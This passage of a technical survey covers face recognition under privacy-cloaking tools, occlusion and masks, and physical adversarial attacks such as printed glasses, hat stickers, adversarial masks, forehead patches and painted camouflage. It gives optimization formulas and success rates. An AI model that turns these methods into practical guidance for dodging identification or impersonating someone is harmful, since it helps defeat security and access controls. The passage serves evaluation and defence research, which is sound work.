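The test gallery held about 1,000 people: 500 users of the tool, the ten targets and 500 others. It contained the users' remaining photographs, unaltered, and photographs of the targets that had not been used to compute the attack. Enrolling one more unaltered photograph of a user therefore breaks an assumption of LowKey but not of this method, although each extra photograph gives the search another chance to find the user.

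When the researchers computed the changes on ArcFace and tested them on five other models, the average results on LFW were:

| Outcome | Rank 1 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| User absent from the list | 78% | 68% |
| One of the targets on the list | 37% | 58% |

Only the first row measures privacy, and its values fall as the list gets longer. In a small test, Tencent's search service identified all 20 original faces. When given the altered versions, it ranked a target first for 6 and in the top five for 16. These counts do not show how often the user was still on the list.

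TIP-IM computes a new change for each photograph. OPOM, short for "one person one mask", computes a single pattern that a user can add to all their photographs. AdvCloak also makes a pattern for each person, but uses a generative network to make it look more natural. A reusable pattern must work on photographs that were not used to compute it. Two photographs altered with the same pattern may also still match each other, which matters if a searcher has enrolled one of them.

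None of these tools protects a user in photos taken by someone else. If the probe comes from a security camera, only altering the gallery can help.

### Whether the protection lasts

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that altering enrolled photographs cannot protect users in the long run. Once a searcher has copied a photograph, the user cannot change it again, but the searcher can keep changing the model. The alteration therefore has to defeat every model the searcher might use for as long as the user's face stays recognizable.

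A searcher can train a model to resist a known tool. The researchers ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of 265 people and trained a network to recognize both the altered and the original versions. Before this training, the tools raised the network's error rate for a protected user from 8% to between 55% and 77%. After the training, the rate was no higher than for an average person. A separate detector identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so a searcher could discard them and keep any unaltered ones.

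A searcher can also wait for a newer recognition model that the alterations don't fool. The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, worked only against the network used to compute its alterations. The April 2021 version worked against several older models but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey still defeated MagFace but largely failed against a version of OpenAI's general image model CLIP that had been adapted to faces. LowKey raised that model's error rate from about 8% on unaltered photographs to only 16%.

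Users also could not regain protection by updating their software. One model's error rate was 100% when all of a user's altered photographs carried the new Fawkes alteration, but only 6% when half carried the old one.

The adapted CLIP model was slightly less accurate than the best face models on ordinary photographs, so a company could keep its main model and run the CLIP model only when the main one found no confident match. In the researchers' tests, this kept the main model's accuracy and most of the CLIP model's resistance to attacks.

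The evidence is limited because the researchers tested one protected user at a time on curated, pre-aligned photographs. A new tool could also be designed to defeat CLIP, but it would help protect only future photographs, not those already copied. Even a perfect tool would come too late for people with unaltered pictures online from before 2020, because a searcher could use those pictures alone.

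A later revision of *Ulixes* (2020) accepts the criticism and calls for protection that does not rely on data poisoning. Altering probes only partly avoids the problem, since a searcher can store an unidentified photograph and search again with a newer model. Developers continue to release tools, including MASQUE in 2025 and Flux-Guard in 2026, but success against current models does not show that a tool will work against future ones.

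Defences have also continued to develop. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, a paper on software that replaces faces, reports that training on altered images reduced the effect of distortions such as artificial fog, and that a simple smoothing filter weakened adversarial noise. But smoothing alone may not stop a tool designed to withstand it, since LowKey images computed with the blurred copy still fooled models that smoothed every image first. It is therefore reasonable to expect short-term protection from such tools, but the case for permanent protection is weak.

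### What an evaluation has to vary

An evaluator should repeat an identification test at several gallery sizes, resetting the threshold each time to keep the same false positive identification rate. Otherwise, a master face will seem more dangerous in a larger gallery partly because the threshold is too loose. The enrolled people should also resemble those in the intended deployment, and at least some should be people the attacker did not use to compute the master faces.

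Enrolling more photographs per person makes a master face more likely to match that person, and makes a privacy user more likely to leave at least one photograph unaltered. If users alter each photograph independently with a probability of 95%, only 36% of those with 20 enrolled photographs will have altered them all, so a test in which every enrolled photograph is altered describes a minority of such users.

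The share of altered enrolments should therefore range from none to all, with a separate result for exactly one unaltered photograph. The effect of that photograph depends on how the system combines a person's enrolments. Suppose it scores 0.65 against a new probe, while nine altered photographs score 0 and their embeddings are at right angles to it and to one another. A system that uses the best match gives the person a score of 0.65. A system that averages the ten embeddings gives

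$$\frac{0.65}{\sqrt{10}}\approx0.21$$

At a threshold of 0.30, the first system finds the person and the second does not. A searcher who suspects altered photographs can switch from averaging to the best match without collecting new pictures, so an evaluator should test both rules.

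## How ordinary occlusion and partial faces reduce accuracy

A scarf, a hand or a surgical mask can make face recognition fail without anyone intending it. *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion* (Zeng, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers, 2020) describes the usual situation as a missing-data problem, in which the gallery photograph shows the whole face and the probe shows only part of it. The causes it lists include accessories, hands, glare, a turned head and a face cut off by the edge of the picture.

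### How a covering does harm

A covering can make recognition fail before the network computes an embedding. The detector may find no face, or the software may misplace the landmarks it uses for alignment. Zeng and colleagues note that many older methods align a face by its eyes, which sunglasses or hair may hide. A misplaced landmark shifts the crop, so the network receives a face in the wrong position.

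Even when detection and alignment succeed, a covering hides information about identity. It also adds unrelated information, because the network processes a mask like any other part of the picture. Suppose a mask accounts for a quarter of the squared length of an embedding and has the same effect on everyone. A masked photograph then keeps about 87% of its similarity to an unmasked photograph of the same person, because $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$. Photographs of two strangers wearing that mask have a cosine similarity of 0.25 instead of 0.

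Damer, Boutros and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in *Masked Face Recognition*. They asked 48 people to film themselves at home on three days, with and without their own masks, and compared the images using three open models and a commercial product from Neurotechnology. The table gives average similarity scores on each system's own scale.

| System | Pair | No masks | One person masked | Both masked |
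|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | Same person | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| SphereFace | Different people | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| ArcFace | Same person | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| ArcFace | Different people | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Neurotechnology | Same person | 112 | 67 | 102 |
| Neurotechnology | Different people | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6.7 |

SphereFace gave pairs of masked strangers about the same score, on average, as it gave a masked person paired with their own unmasked photograph. A threshold low enough to accept the masked person would also accept many pairs of masked strangers. ArcFace and the commercial product separated the two kinds of pairs much better, but scores between strangers still rose when both wore masks. Mixing masked and unmasked photographs in a gallery is therefore risky, because a masked stranger will tend to match the masked entries.

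### Counting images in which no face is found

An accuracy figure that covers only detected faces can leave out many of the failures. In tests by Damer and colleagues, the detector used with the open models failed in 4.4% of comparisons between a masked probe and an unmasked reference. The commercial product processed every image after the researchers set its quality thresholds to zero.

If $F$ is the share of comparisons that fail in this way, and the system treats each failure as a non-match, the overall error rates are

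$$\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}=F+(1-F)\,\mathrm{FNMR}\qquad\qquad\mathrm{FMR}_{\text{all}}=(1-F)\,\mathrm{FMR}$$

At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace rejected 4.3% of same-person pairs when faces were detected. Counting detection failures as rejections raises this to 8.5%. In a search, a probe without a detectable face likewise counts as a miss if the person is enrolled, but causes no false alarm if the person is not enrolled.

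A traveller who fails the face check at a border gate usually goes to an officer, who may also have to judge a masked face. Damer and colleagues tested 12 people with experience in developing biometric systems. These experts made no errors on unmasked faces. When they saw a tight crop of the face, masks raised their equal error rate to 2.6%, close to ArcFace's 2.8%. With a wider crop that showed more of the hair, the rate was 0.3%, but hair is a less reliable cue when the passport photograph is several years old.

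The OODFace results for commercial services depend heavily on the counting rule. Kang and colleagues placed blocks of various shapes and sizes over LFW photographs and submitted the image pairs to three services.

| Service | Pairs refused | Accuracy on accepted pairs | Accuracy with refusals counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 39.9% | 97.9% | 58.8% |
| iFLYTEK | 29.5% | 86.9% | 61.2% |
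| Tencent | 40.4% | 98.8% | 58.9% |

iFLYTEK is the worst of the three on accepted pairs and the best on all pairs. The last column is harsh, however, because half of the LFW pairs show different people, and refusing such a pair lets no impostor in. If half of Tencent's refusals were of this kind, counting them as correct would raise its accuracy from 58.9% to 79.1%. Separate false match and false non-match rates avoid the ambiguity.

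The open models in OODFace appear much more accurate, partly because Kang and colleagues aligned the photographs before covering them. With random blocks, accuracy ranged from 86.1% for SphereFace to 98.4% for AdaFace. It ranged from 83.2% to 96.9% with simulated frost on the lens, and from 89.2% to 98.9% with splashes of rain or mud. An added fringe and glasses did less harm, with accuracies between 93.2% and 99.3%.

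### Which parts of the face matter

Hiding the eyes reduces accuracy far more than hiding the mouth. Qiu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features*, covered nine areas of the face with everyday objects such as books, cups and sunglasses. They searched for each person in a MegaFace gallery containing up to a million photographs of other people. Without coverings, their ordinary network ranked the right person first in 73.6% of searches, and a second version, trained further on covered faces, did so in 72.5%. The table shows how many percentage points each network lost when faces were covered.

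| Area covered | Loss, ordinary network | Loss after training on covered faces |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Right eye | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Left eye | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Right half | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Left half | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Lower face | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Nose | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| Both eyes | 22.3 | 7.8 |
| Upper face | 24.1 | 10.8 |

Training cannot recover hidden information, so the accuracy loss it removed must have come from how the ordinary network handled the covering and the visible parts of the face. This was nearly three quarters of the loss when the nose was covered and just over half when the upper face was covered. The upper face also had the largest remaining loss in the table, at 10.8 points.

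Accuracy falls in the same order in verification. The ordinary network classified 99.4% of LFW pairs correctly when the faces were uncovered, 88.3% when both eyes were covered and 81.1% when the upper face was covered.

The coverings differed in size, so area could explain some of this. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) controlled for size in *Multiscale Dynamic Graph Representation for Biometric Recognition with Occlusions* by always covering 30% of the face. At a false match rate of 0.1%, their system accepted 47% of same-person pairs with the upper part covered, and 77% to 81% with the left, right or lower part covered. The upper face therefore matters more even when the covered area is equal.

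Real accessories had a smaller effect in controlled photographs. Qiu and colleagues tested an ArcFace model on the AR dataset of 126 people, using one gallery photograph per person. The model identified 95.0% of the faces in sunglasses and 99.7% of those in scarves. A gallery this small contains few lookalikes, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy in a large search.

### Verification and identification with covered faces

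Ren and colleagues tested the same models on verification and closed-set identification. For verification, they used the standard LFW pairs and covered one photograph in each pair. For identification, they searched for 1,000 covered faces in a gallery of 1,000 people with one uncovered photograph each. Their baseline was LightCNN-9, a small convolutional network. Their own system, MS-DGR, adds a way of comparing only the visible parts of a face. Each cell lists the baseline figure first, then the MS-DGR figure.

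| Covering | 100% minus equal error rate | Same-person pairs accepted at FMR 0.1% | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 30% of the face | 86.0% / 93.8% | 22.5% / 73.1% | 65.5% / 80.2% |
| Rectangle, 50% | 76.5% / 84.8% | 8.5% / 30.0% | 26.2% / 37.2% |
| Irregular shape, 20% | 78.1% / 86.4% | 9.3% / 37.6% | 36.9% / 46.8% |
| Irregular shape, 30% | 61.1% / 77.6% | 1.3% / 35.5% | 18.9% / 27.6% |
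| Simulated face mask | 81.0% / 88.9% | 15.4% / 40.5% | 55.5% / 70.1% |
| Real coverings | 60.3% / 83.6% | 0.5% / 33.9% | 6.1% / 40.7% |

The first row shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead. The baseline's 86.0% accuracy corresponds to an equal error rate of 14.0%, which means accepting about one impostor in seven, too many for a bank. At the stricter threshold, which admits one impostor in 1,000, the same network rejects more than three quarters of genuine users.

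The system still ranks the right person first in 65.5% of searches because a closed-set search has no threshold. A watchlist search needs a threshold, and if it were set at a false match rate of 0.1%, searching a gallery of 1,000 people would falsely match about 63% of people who aren't in it, assuming the comparisons were independent. To reduce these false matches, the operator would have to raise the threshold, and the system would then find fewer than 22.5% of the listed people.

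The strict-threshold results are imprecise because only three false matches among 3,000 different-person pairs determine the threshold. The figures in the row for real coverings are not directly comparable with those above it, because that row uses different photographs and a search gallery with about 170 photographs for each of 525 people.

The damage grows with the covered area, and much faster at a strict threshold. These are the results for MS-DGR with rectangles:

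| Area covered | 100% minus equal error rate | Same-person pairs accepted at FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.3% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 96.7% | 78.6% |
| 30% | 93.8% | 73.1% |
| 40% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| 50% | 84.8% | 30.0% |

Irregular shapes covering 20% of the face reduced both systems' accuracy more than rectangles covering 30%, so the effect depends on more than area. This is probably because each rectangle covered one side of the face, while the irregular shapes could fall anywhere, including the centre.

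Occlusion reduces accuracy more when the gallery is large. Qiu and colleagues pasted objects at random positions on the probe images in a MegaFace search. The ordinary network's rank-1 accuracy dropped from 73.6% to 32.0% with objects that cover about 19% of an LFW face, and to 7.7% with objects that cover about 43%.

Covering the face in both photographs reduces accuracy more than covering it in one, since fewer parts of the face are visible in both. On LFW pairs with realistic simulated coverings, a CosFace model was 88.2% accurate with one face covered and 71.3% accurate with both covered.

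### Official tests with face masks

Mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic led NIST to test how masks affect face recognition. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) examined software that developers had submitted before the pandemic. The researchers digitally drew masks onto photographs and used the software to compare the results with unmasked photographs of the same people.

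ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the test covered 89 algorithms and 6.2 million photographs. The most accurate algorithms failed to verify about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people with masks. Some other algorithms that were competitive on unmasked faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked images.

False matches, by contrast, declined modestly in NIST's tests, and NIST concluded that masks did not undermine this aspect of security. This is consistent with the scores Damer and colleagues measured when only one person wore a mask, but it may not hold when both faces are masked. Error rates also varied with mask design. They were generally lower with round masks, and higher with black masks than with light blue ones.

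A second NIST report, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), followed in November 2020. It added algorithms that NIST had received after the pandemic began, and found evidence that some developers had adapted their software to masks. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report* says error rates fell by about a quarter on average, but accuracy was still significantly lower than on uncovered faces. Both NIST reports describe software from 2020, so their figures are not error rates for current products.

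NIST tested only verification in both reports. The November report deferred one-to-many results to future editions, so neither report shows how often a search would miss a masked person. The US Department of Homeland Security ran its own test in 2020 on more realistic images and, according to Damer and colleagues, also found a significant loss of accuracy.

In an academic test of how masks affect searches, Qiu and colleagues added simulated masks to the MegaFace probes and left the gallery unmasked. CosFace ranked the right person first in 57.2% of searches and ArcFace in 54.7%, compared with about 77% for both models without masks. The search had no threshold, so a watchlist system, which uses one, would probably miss more people.

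### Real and simulated coverings

An evaluator can apply a simulated covering to thousands of existing photographs in exactly the same way. Zeng and colleagues rank the common test designs from most to least realistic: real accessories, partial faces, simulated objects, plain rectangles, and pasted images unrelated to faces.

Damer and colleagues compared real masks with simulated ones made by NIST's method. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that each system rejected at a false match rate of at most 0.1%, excluding cases where it failed to find a face.

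| System | No masks | Real mask on the probe | Simulated mask on the probe | Real masks on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| SphereFace | 9.2% | 79.2% | 46.3% | 91.4% |
| VGGFace | 10.0% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 77.0% |
| Neurotechnology | 0% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.02% |

Real masks did more harm than simulated ones to every system except ArcFace, though ArcFace's equal error rate was also higher with real masks (2.8% compared with 1.2%). Real masks vary in shape and fit, cast shadows and reflect light. Lighting may account for part of the gap, because half of the real-mask videos were recorded with the room lights on, while the simulated masks were added to pictures taken with the lights off. The researchers used a single simulated design in one colour, so their result doesn't show how far NIST's figures, which cover several designs, understate the effect of real masks.

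The commercial product did better when both photographs showed masked faces than when only one did, while the open models did worse. Asking users to enrol a second, masked photograph could therefore improve accuracy with one product and reduce it with another. All these results come from 48 people, and many images are frames from the same video, so small differences between systems are unreliable.

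### Training on covered faces

The simplest technical response is to include covered faces in the training data. Qiu and colleagues pasted nine kinds of object, including scarves, phones and hands, onto half a million training photographs. Rank-1 accuracy on MegaFace, averaged over the nine covered areas, rose from 60.0% to 67.9%.

On uncovered faces, however, rank-1 accuracy fell by 1.1 points, and accuracy on ordinary LFW pairs fell from 99.4% to 99.1%. The LFW drop is small, but it means nearly 50% more errors. The trade-off could be a poor one for a system that rarely processes covered faces.

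### Discarding corrupted features

A network can also learn which of its internal features a covering has corrupted. Another approach, blacking out the covered pixels beforehand, gave mixed results when Ren and colleagues tried it on images of irises. It reduced one network's false non-match rate from 45% to 6% with 30% of the iris covered, but made two other networks perform worse with 50% covered.

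FROM, the method of Qiu and colleagues, works on the features instead of the pixels:

1. The network computes a grid of features from the aligned face.
2. A small additional network, the mask decoder, assigns each feature a weight between 0 and 1.
3. The software multiplies the features by these weights, which suppresses those that the covering has affected.
4. The last layer turns the result into an embedding.

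During training, another component uses the weights to predict which part of a 5-by-5 grid the object covers. It chooses among 225 rectangles and one option for an uncovered face. This trains the mask decoder to respond to where the object is. The weights worked slightly better than either keeping or deleting each feature entirely, probably because partly corrupted features still carry some information.

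FROM raised average rank-1 accuracy on covered faces to 69.9%. Training on covered faces alone produced about 80% of that gain. FROM's extra mechanism helped more at a strict threshold. With about 43% of the face covered and a nominal false match rate of 1 in 10,000, FROM accepted 65.0% of same-person pairs, compared with 50.9% for training on covered faces alone. The size of this improvement is uncertain because LFW has too few different-person pairs to set that threshold accurately.

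On uncovered faces, FROM was no less accurate than the ordinary network and reached 75.3% in the MegaFace search. ArcFace and CosFace models scored about 77% on the same test, so choosing FROM over them would still lower accuracy by about two points. FROM also needs extra computation for its mask decoder, though far less than an earlier method that required nine separately trained networks. When Qiu and colleagues trained FROM on three kinds of covering object and tested it on six others, its accuracy barely changed. They also show an example where FROM predicted the position of a face mask wrongly, an error that may make the network suppress useful features and keep corrupted ones.

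### Matching only the visible parts

MS-DGR represents a face with several sets of local features and an embedding of the whole face. To compare two photographs, it calculates the similarity of each pair of corresponding regions and removes those that score below average. It then compares the remaining regions and their arrangement.

Suppose four regions in two photographs of one person have similarity scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.0, because a hand covers the last two. The average is 0.40, and removing the two lowest scores raises it to 0.75. Removing them also raises the average for photographs of two different people. If their regions score 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.40. A developer who adds this step therefore has to set a new threshold.

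The rule also depends on at least half of the face being visible. It removes roughly half of the regions, so when a covering hides more than that, some covered regions remain in the comparison. In tests on irises, errors rose sharply once more than 40% of the iris was covered. On faces, the share of same-person pairs accepted at the strict threshold fell from 57% at 40% coverage to 30% at 50% coverage.

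On uncovered faces, adding the method to two ArcFace networks made little difference at looser thresholds but helped at the strictest one. On MegaFace, with no false matches allowed, the share of same-person pairs accepted rose from 89.4% to 93.9% for one network and from 78.2% to 89.8% for the other. The method's main drawback is the extra computation in searches. An ordinary search compares fixed vectors, but this method chooses regions based on both photographs, so the software has to repeat that choice for every gallery entry.

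Another approach is to reconstruct the hidden part of the face before recognition. Qiu and colleagues consider this less effective because the reconstruction has to preserve the person's identity, which the covered pixels no longer show. Kang and colleagues tested three general image restoration methods and found that they helped with some disturbances, such as noise, but could also interfere with recognition.

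### Partial-face studies from 2026

Recent studies report high accuracy, but on small datasets. In *PLGSA-Transformer*, Abdullah (2026) matched masked faces with unmasked ones from 858 people, using a network that focuses on the eyes, brows and forehead. In verification, the system accepted 97.2% of same-person pairs and none of 858 different-person pairs. In a search of all 858 people, it ranked the right person first in only 78.0% of cases and in the top five in 96.0%. This search is closed-set because every probe shows someone in the gallery, although Abdullah calls it open-set.

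The two results are compatible because each search involved 857 strangers, while the verification test had only about one different-person pair for each masked face. A false match rate of 0.03% would probably produce no false match in 858 pairs, yet it would put at least one stranger above the threshold in about 23% of searches. Abdullah lists six searches that returned the wrong person, with similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. The verification threshold was about 0.65, so the system would have accepted all six strangers in a one-to-one check, which makes the absence of false matches in the verification test weak evidence of security.

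Abdullah's system also loosens the threshold when it estimates that more of the face is covered. This could help genuine users, but it would also give impostors a reason to cover more of their faces. In practice, the estimates hardly varied, and the threshold changed by only 3% to 4%. Most people in the data had photographs with only one type of mask, which limited what the network could learn about different degrees of covering.

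*A Comparative Transfer-Learning Study of CNN Backbones for Partial Face Recognition* (Kubba, Alsalama and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.4% accuracy on a collection of 112 people. All of them wore glasses, and some images had artificial coverings over the nose or mouth, but none included real masks, hands or scarves. When each person was given equal weight, average accuracy was only 84.6%, so the system recognized some people much less reliably than the overall figure suggests.

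That system was a FaceNet model with a new classification layer. Two networks pretrained on general photographs stayed below 10%, but the researchers adjusted the training only for FaceNet and acknowledge that the gap might shrink if they did the same for the other two. Each result comes from a single run. The training and test sets contain the same 112 people, so the experiment does not measure how well the system would recognize someone who enrolled after training.

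## Glasses, patches, masks and makeup designed to deceive

An attacker in front of a camera has to wear, paint or project any change to their appearance, and faint pixel noise is unlikely to survive this process. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a network digitally by changing the pixels on a face by an average of 1.7 levels. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, about 13 times the size of that digital change.

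Wearable attacks use strong colours in a limited area. The eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues designed cover about 6.5% of the aligned image. In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) list four constraints on such attacks. A printer or projector must be able to produce the pattern. The pattern must work at different distances, angles and light levels, because the wearer cannot adjust it. It must also survive the lens, the sensor and image compression, and it should not look so odd that a guard stops the wearer.

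### Optimizing a pattern for many conditions

Let the mask $M$ be 1 where the object covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and let $p$ be the pattern on the object. The image of the person wearing it is

$$x_p=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p$$

The attacker can choose any printable colours for $p$ but cannot change anything outside the mask. To make the pattern work in more than one photograph, the optimization averages over random transformations $t$, such as small shifts, rotations and changes of brightness. For dodging, it solves

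$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[\cos\big(f(t(x_p)),f(r)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

where, as before, $f$ computes the embedding and $r$ is the reference photograph. For impersonation, the first term changes sign. The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(p)$ adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low produces smooth patterns, which cameras record more faithfully.

Suppose one pattern gives the wearer a similarity score of 0.10 facing the camera and 0.50 with the head turned, while another gives 0.25 in both poses. The averages are 0.30 and 0.25, so minimizing the average selects the second pattern, which also stays below a threshold of 0.30 in both poses. But if the first pattern scored 0.05 and 0.40, its average would be 0.225, and it would be selected even though it fails when the wearer turns. Evaluators should therefore report success separately for each condition.

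### The plain-covering control

Any covering hides part of the face, so an evaluator needs a plain covering of the same size in the same place as a control to measure how much an adversarial pattern adds. The change in recognition results between the bare face and the plain covering measures the effect of concealment, and the change between the plain covering and the adversarial one measures the effect of the pattern.

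Testing a covering with random colours shows whether any busy pattern would fool the system. Testing one printed with part of a stranger's face shows whether an optimized pattern is more effective than adding someone else's features.

### Printed glasses

In the 2016 study, three of the researchers wore the printed frames. The study tested closed-set identification with two networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143, and the attackers had full knowledge of both. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows. The study measured success as the share of images that the network misclassified.

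In five of the six dodging tests, the network misclassified at least 97% of the images. In the sixth, frames of the usual size never caused the 10-person network to misclassify the wearer, but larger frames did in 80% of images. Sharif and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to associate glasses with the wearer, who was the only one of the ten people to wear them in the training photographs.

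Four of the six impersonations succeeded in 88% to 100% of images, and the other two succeeded in about 16%. When the researchers also required the network to be confident, two stayed at 100%, two fell to 75% and 48%, and the weakest two fell to zero.

Sharif and colleagues compared the adversarial frames only with bare faces. When they digitally added randomly coloured glasses to photographs, several pairs were enough to evade recognition by Face++, a commercial service, so part of the frames' effect may not depend on their optimized pattern.

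Their follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), used ordinary glasses as a control in digital tests. They caused a network trained to recognize 143 people to misidentify the wearer in 27% of attempts. After the researchers added glasses to the training photographs, that rate fell to 5%, but adversarial glasses still succeeded every time. With a smaller type of network, ordinary glasses still caused misidentification in 22% of attempts after such training.

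Three people then wore the new glasses in videos used to test four networks. On average, the networks misclassified 97% of frames in the dodging tests and identified the wearer as the target in 68% of frames in the impersonation tests. The impersonation figure overstates the risk of a particular person being impersonated, because the researchers switched targets when an attempt failed, trying 22 targets to obtain 12 impersonations.

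Lighting and head pose also affected success. For one wearer, dodging under varied lighting succeeded 88% of the time when the optimization modeled the light and 40% when it did not. On two of the networks, turning the head 10 degrees up, down or sideways roughly halved the odds of success.

### A sticker on a hat

*AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) attacked ArcFace with a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. Komkov and Petiushko made a separate sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36. The task was open-set dodging. They reported similarity scores instead of a success rate because success depends on the operator's threshold.

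The control was a plain hat. The sticker covers only the hat, so it hides no more of the face. Compared with the plain hat, the sticker usually lowered the wearer's similarity to their own reference photograph by more than 0.5. Nine of the ten scores with the sticker were below 0.2, while the thresholds that Komkov and Petiushko cite for ArcFace range from 0.328 to 0.823. The two smallest reductions were for children under 10, whose scores were already lower with the plain hat.

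Four of the ten people repeated the test in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. The stickers still worked, but less well as the head tilted back and less of the sticker was visible. They also lowered similarity scores on other networks, but by less.

### A mask that works for anyone

The glasses and stickers were made for particular wearers. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) instead computed one pattern from photographs of 100 people and printed it on masks for 30 others. Each participant walked down a corridor seven times in view of a surveillance camera. The system found the most similar enrolled person and accepted the match if the similarity reached 0.38, a threshold set for a false match rate of 1%. The table shows how often the system recognized the wearer in frames where it found a face.

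| Worn by the participant | Frames with the wearer recognized |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.7% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.6% |

The plain mask lowered recognition by 22 percentage points, and the adversarial pattern on fabric lowered it by another 47, so most of the effect came from deception rather than occlusion. An unoptimized printed face produced about half of that additional 47-point drop, so much of the deception may come from replacing the wearer's mouth and chin with different ones.

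Zolfi and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 participants each mask hid. They treated a participant as identified if the system recognized them in at least seven of ten consecutive frames. The fabric mask hid 29 participants, while no control mask hid more than five.

The attack used full knowledge of the network, but the masks had a similar effect when the researchers scored the recorded faces on other networks. The threshold is loose for a search because, at a false match rate of 1% and with independent comparisons, a gallery of only 30 people would produce a false match for 26% of strangers' images. A stricter threshold would help every mask hide its wearer, including the blue one.

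### Printed face parts and projected light

Depth and infrared cameras can easily detect a flat patch, so Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, optimized the shape and colour of a piece of face that an attacker can 3D-print and stick on. They adjusted 224 numbers in a statistical model of human faces instead of moving thousands of surface points separately. This keeps the piece looking like part of a face and helps the attack transfer to other networks.

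Their main task was verification, and they ran 50 physical tests, compared with 3 to 30 in the seven earlier studies they list. They report that the printed pieces deceived commercial systems, including two phones and two access control systems, and passed the systems' checks for fake faces. The optimization starts from the target's own features, so a suitable control would be the same piece printed before optimization.

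ProjAttacker (2025) projects a computed pattern onto the face with light. According to Wei and colleagues, it models how the camera will record the pattern, so less is lost between computation and capture. The light doesn't cover any of the face, so the natural control is plain light of the same brightness.

### GaP, a patch for the forehead

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a grey, symmetrical forehead patch called GaP (Gaussian Patch). The method needs only similarity scores from ArcFace, not its parameters. It starts with a blank patch, tries a batch of random blurred spots and keeps the one that lowers the wearer's score most. It repeats this for 10,000 to 20,000 queries, occasionally restarting from a blank patch to avoid getting stuck.

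The researchers first added the patch digitally to LFW photographs. The table shows how often each covering pushed a same-person pair below the threshold.

| Covering | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Kaznacheev and colleagues describe the rectangle as grey in one place and as random noise in another. Either way, it barely affects ArcFace, so GaP's success there comes almost entirely from deception. Transferred to FaceNet, GaP succeeds in 86.4% of cases, but a stranger's forehead already fools FaceNet in 68.2%, so the optimized pattern adds only 18 percentage points.

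Most of the patch's effect comes from its lower edge, just above the eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko's stickers similarly worked best low on the forehead and seemed to show raised eyebrows.

Ten people then wore printed patches on video, indoors and outdoors, while walking towards the camera and moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. The software searched for each face in LFW or CelebA, to which Kaznacheev and colleagues had added ten reference photographs of each participant. This is identification, although they call it verification. ArcFace misidentified the participant in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

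They report no error rate for the videos with a plain covering or a bare face, so it is unknown how much of these figures is due to the patch's deceptive design, especially for FaceNet. The limits they state include having few participants, not testing commercial systems or transformers, and not systematically testing a slightly misplaced patch. They also expect human observers to notice the patch.

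### Adversarial Camouflage

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) replaced printed objects with stripes or chevrons that people can paint on their faces in 5 to 10 minutes. The optimization adjusts only the width, angle and colours, so one simple design can suit any face. The researchers computed patterns on four networks and tested them on ten.

They first overlaid the patterns on LFW photographs. Next, they had an image generator, GPT-5.2, paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. Finally, they painted 20 participants and took 1,120 photographs of them, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. The table gives the average share of same-person pairs that the ten networks accepted in verification.

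| Pattern | Generated images | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best chevrons | 26.2% | 80.2% |

On real faces, the optimized chevrons lowered acceptance by 19 points and the random pattern lowered it by nearly 5. The optimization therefore accounts for about 15 points of the loss, compared with 62 in the generated images. The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly overestimated their effect.

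Results also varied widely between networks. With the chevrons, the two FaceNet models accepted only 49% and 55% of same-person pairs. On the painted faces, the three transformers accepted 91% to 94% of pairs, while two convolutional networks, IResNet18 and IResNet100, accepted 97% and 95%. These results do not clearly support the conclusion by Borsukiewicz and colleagues that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

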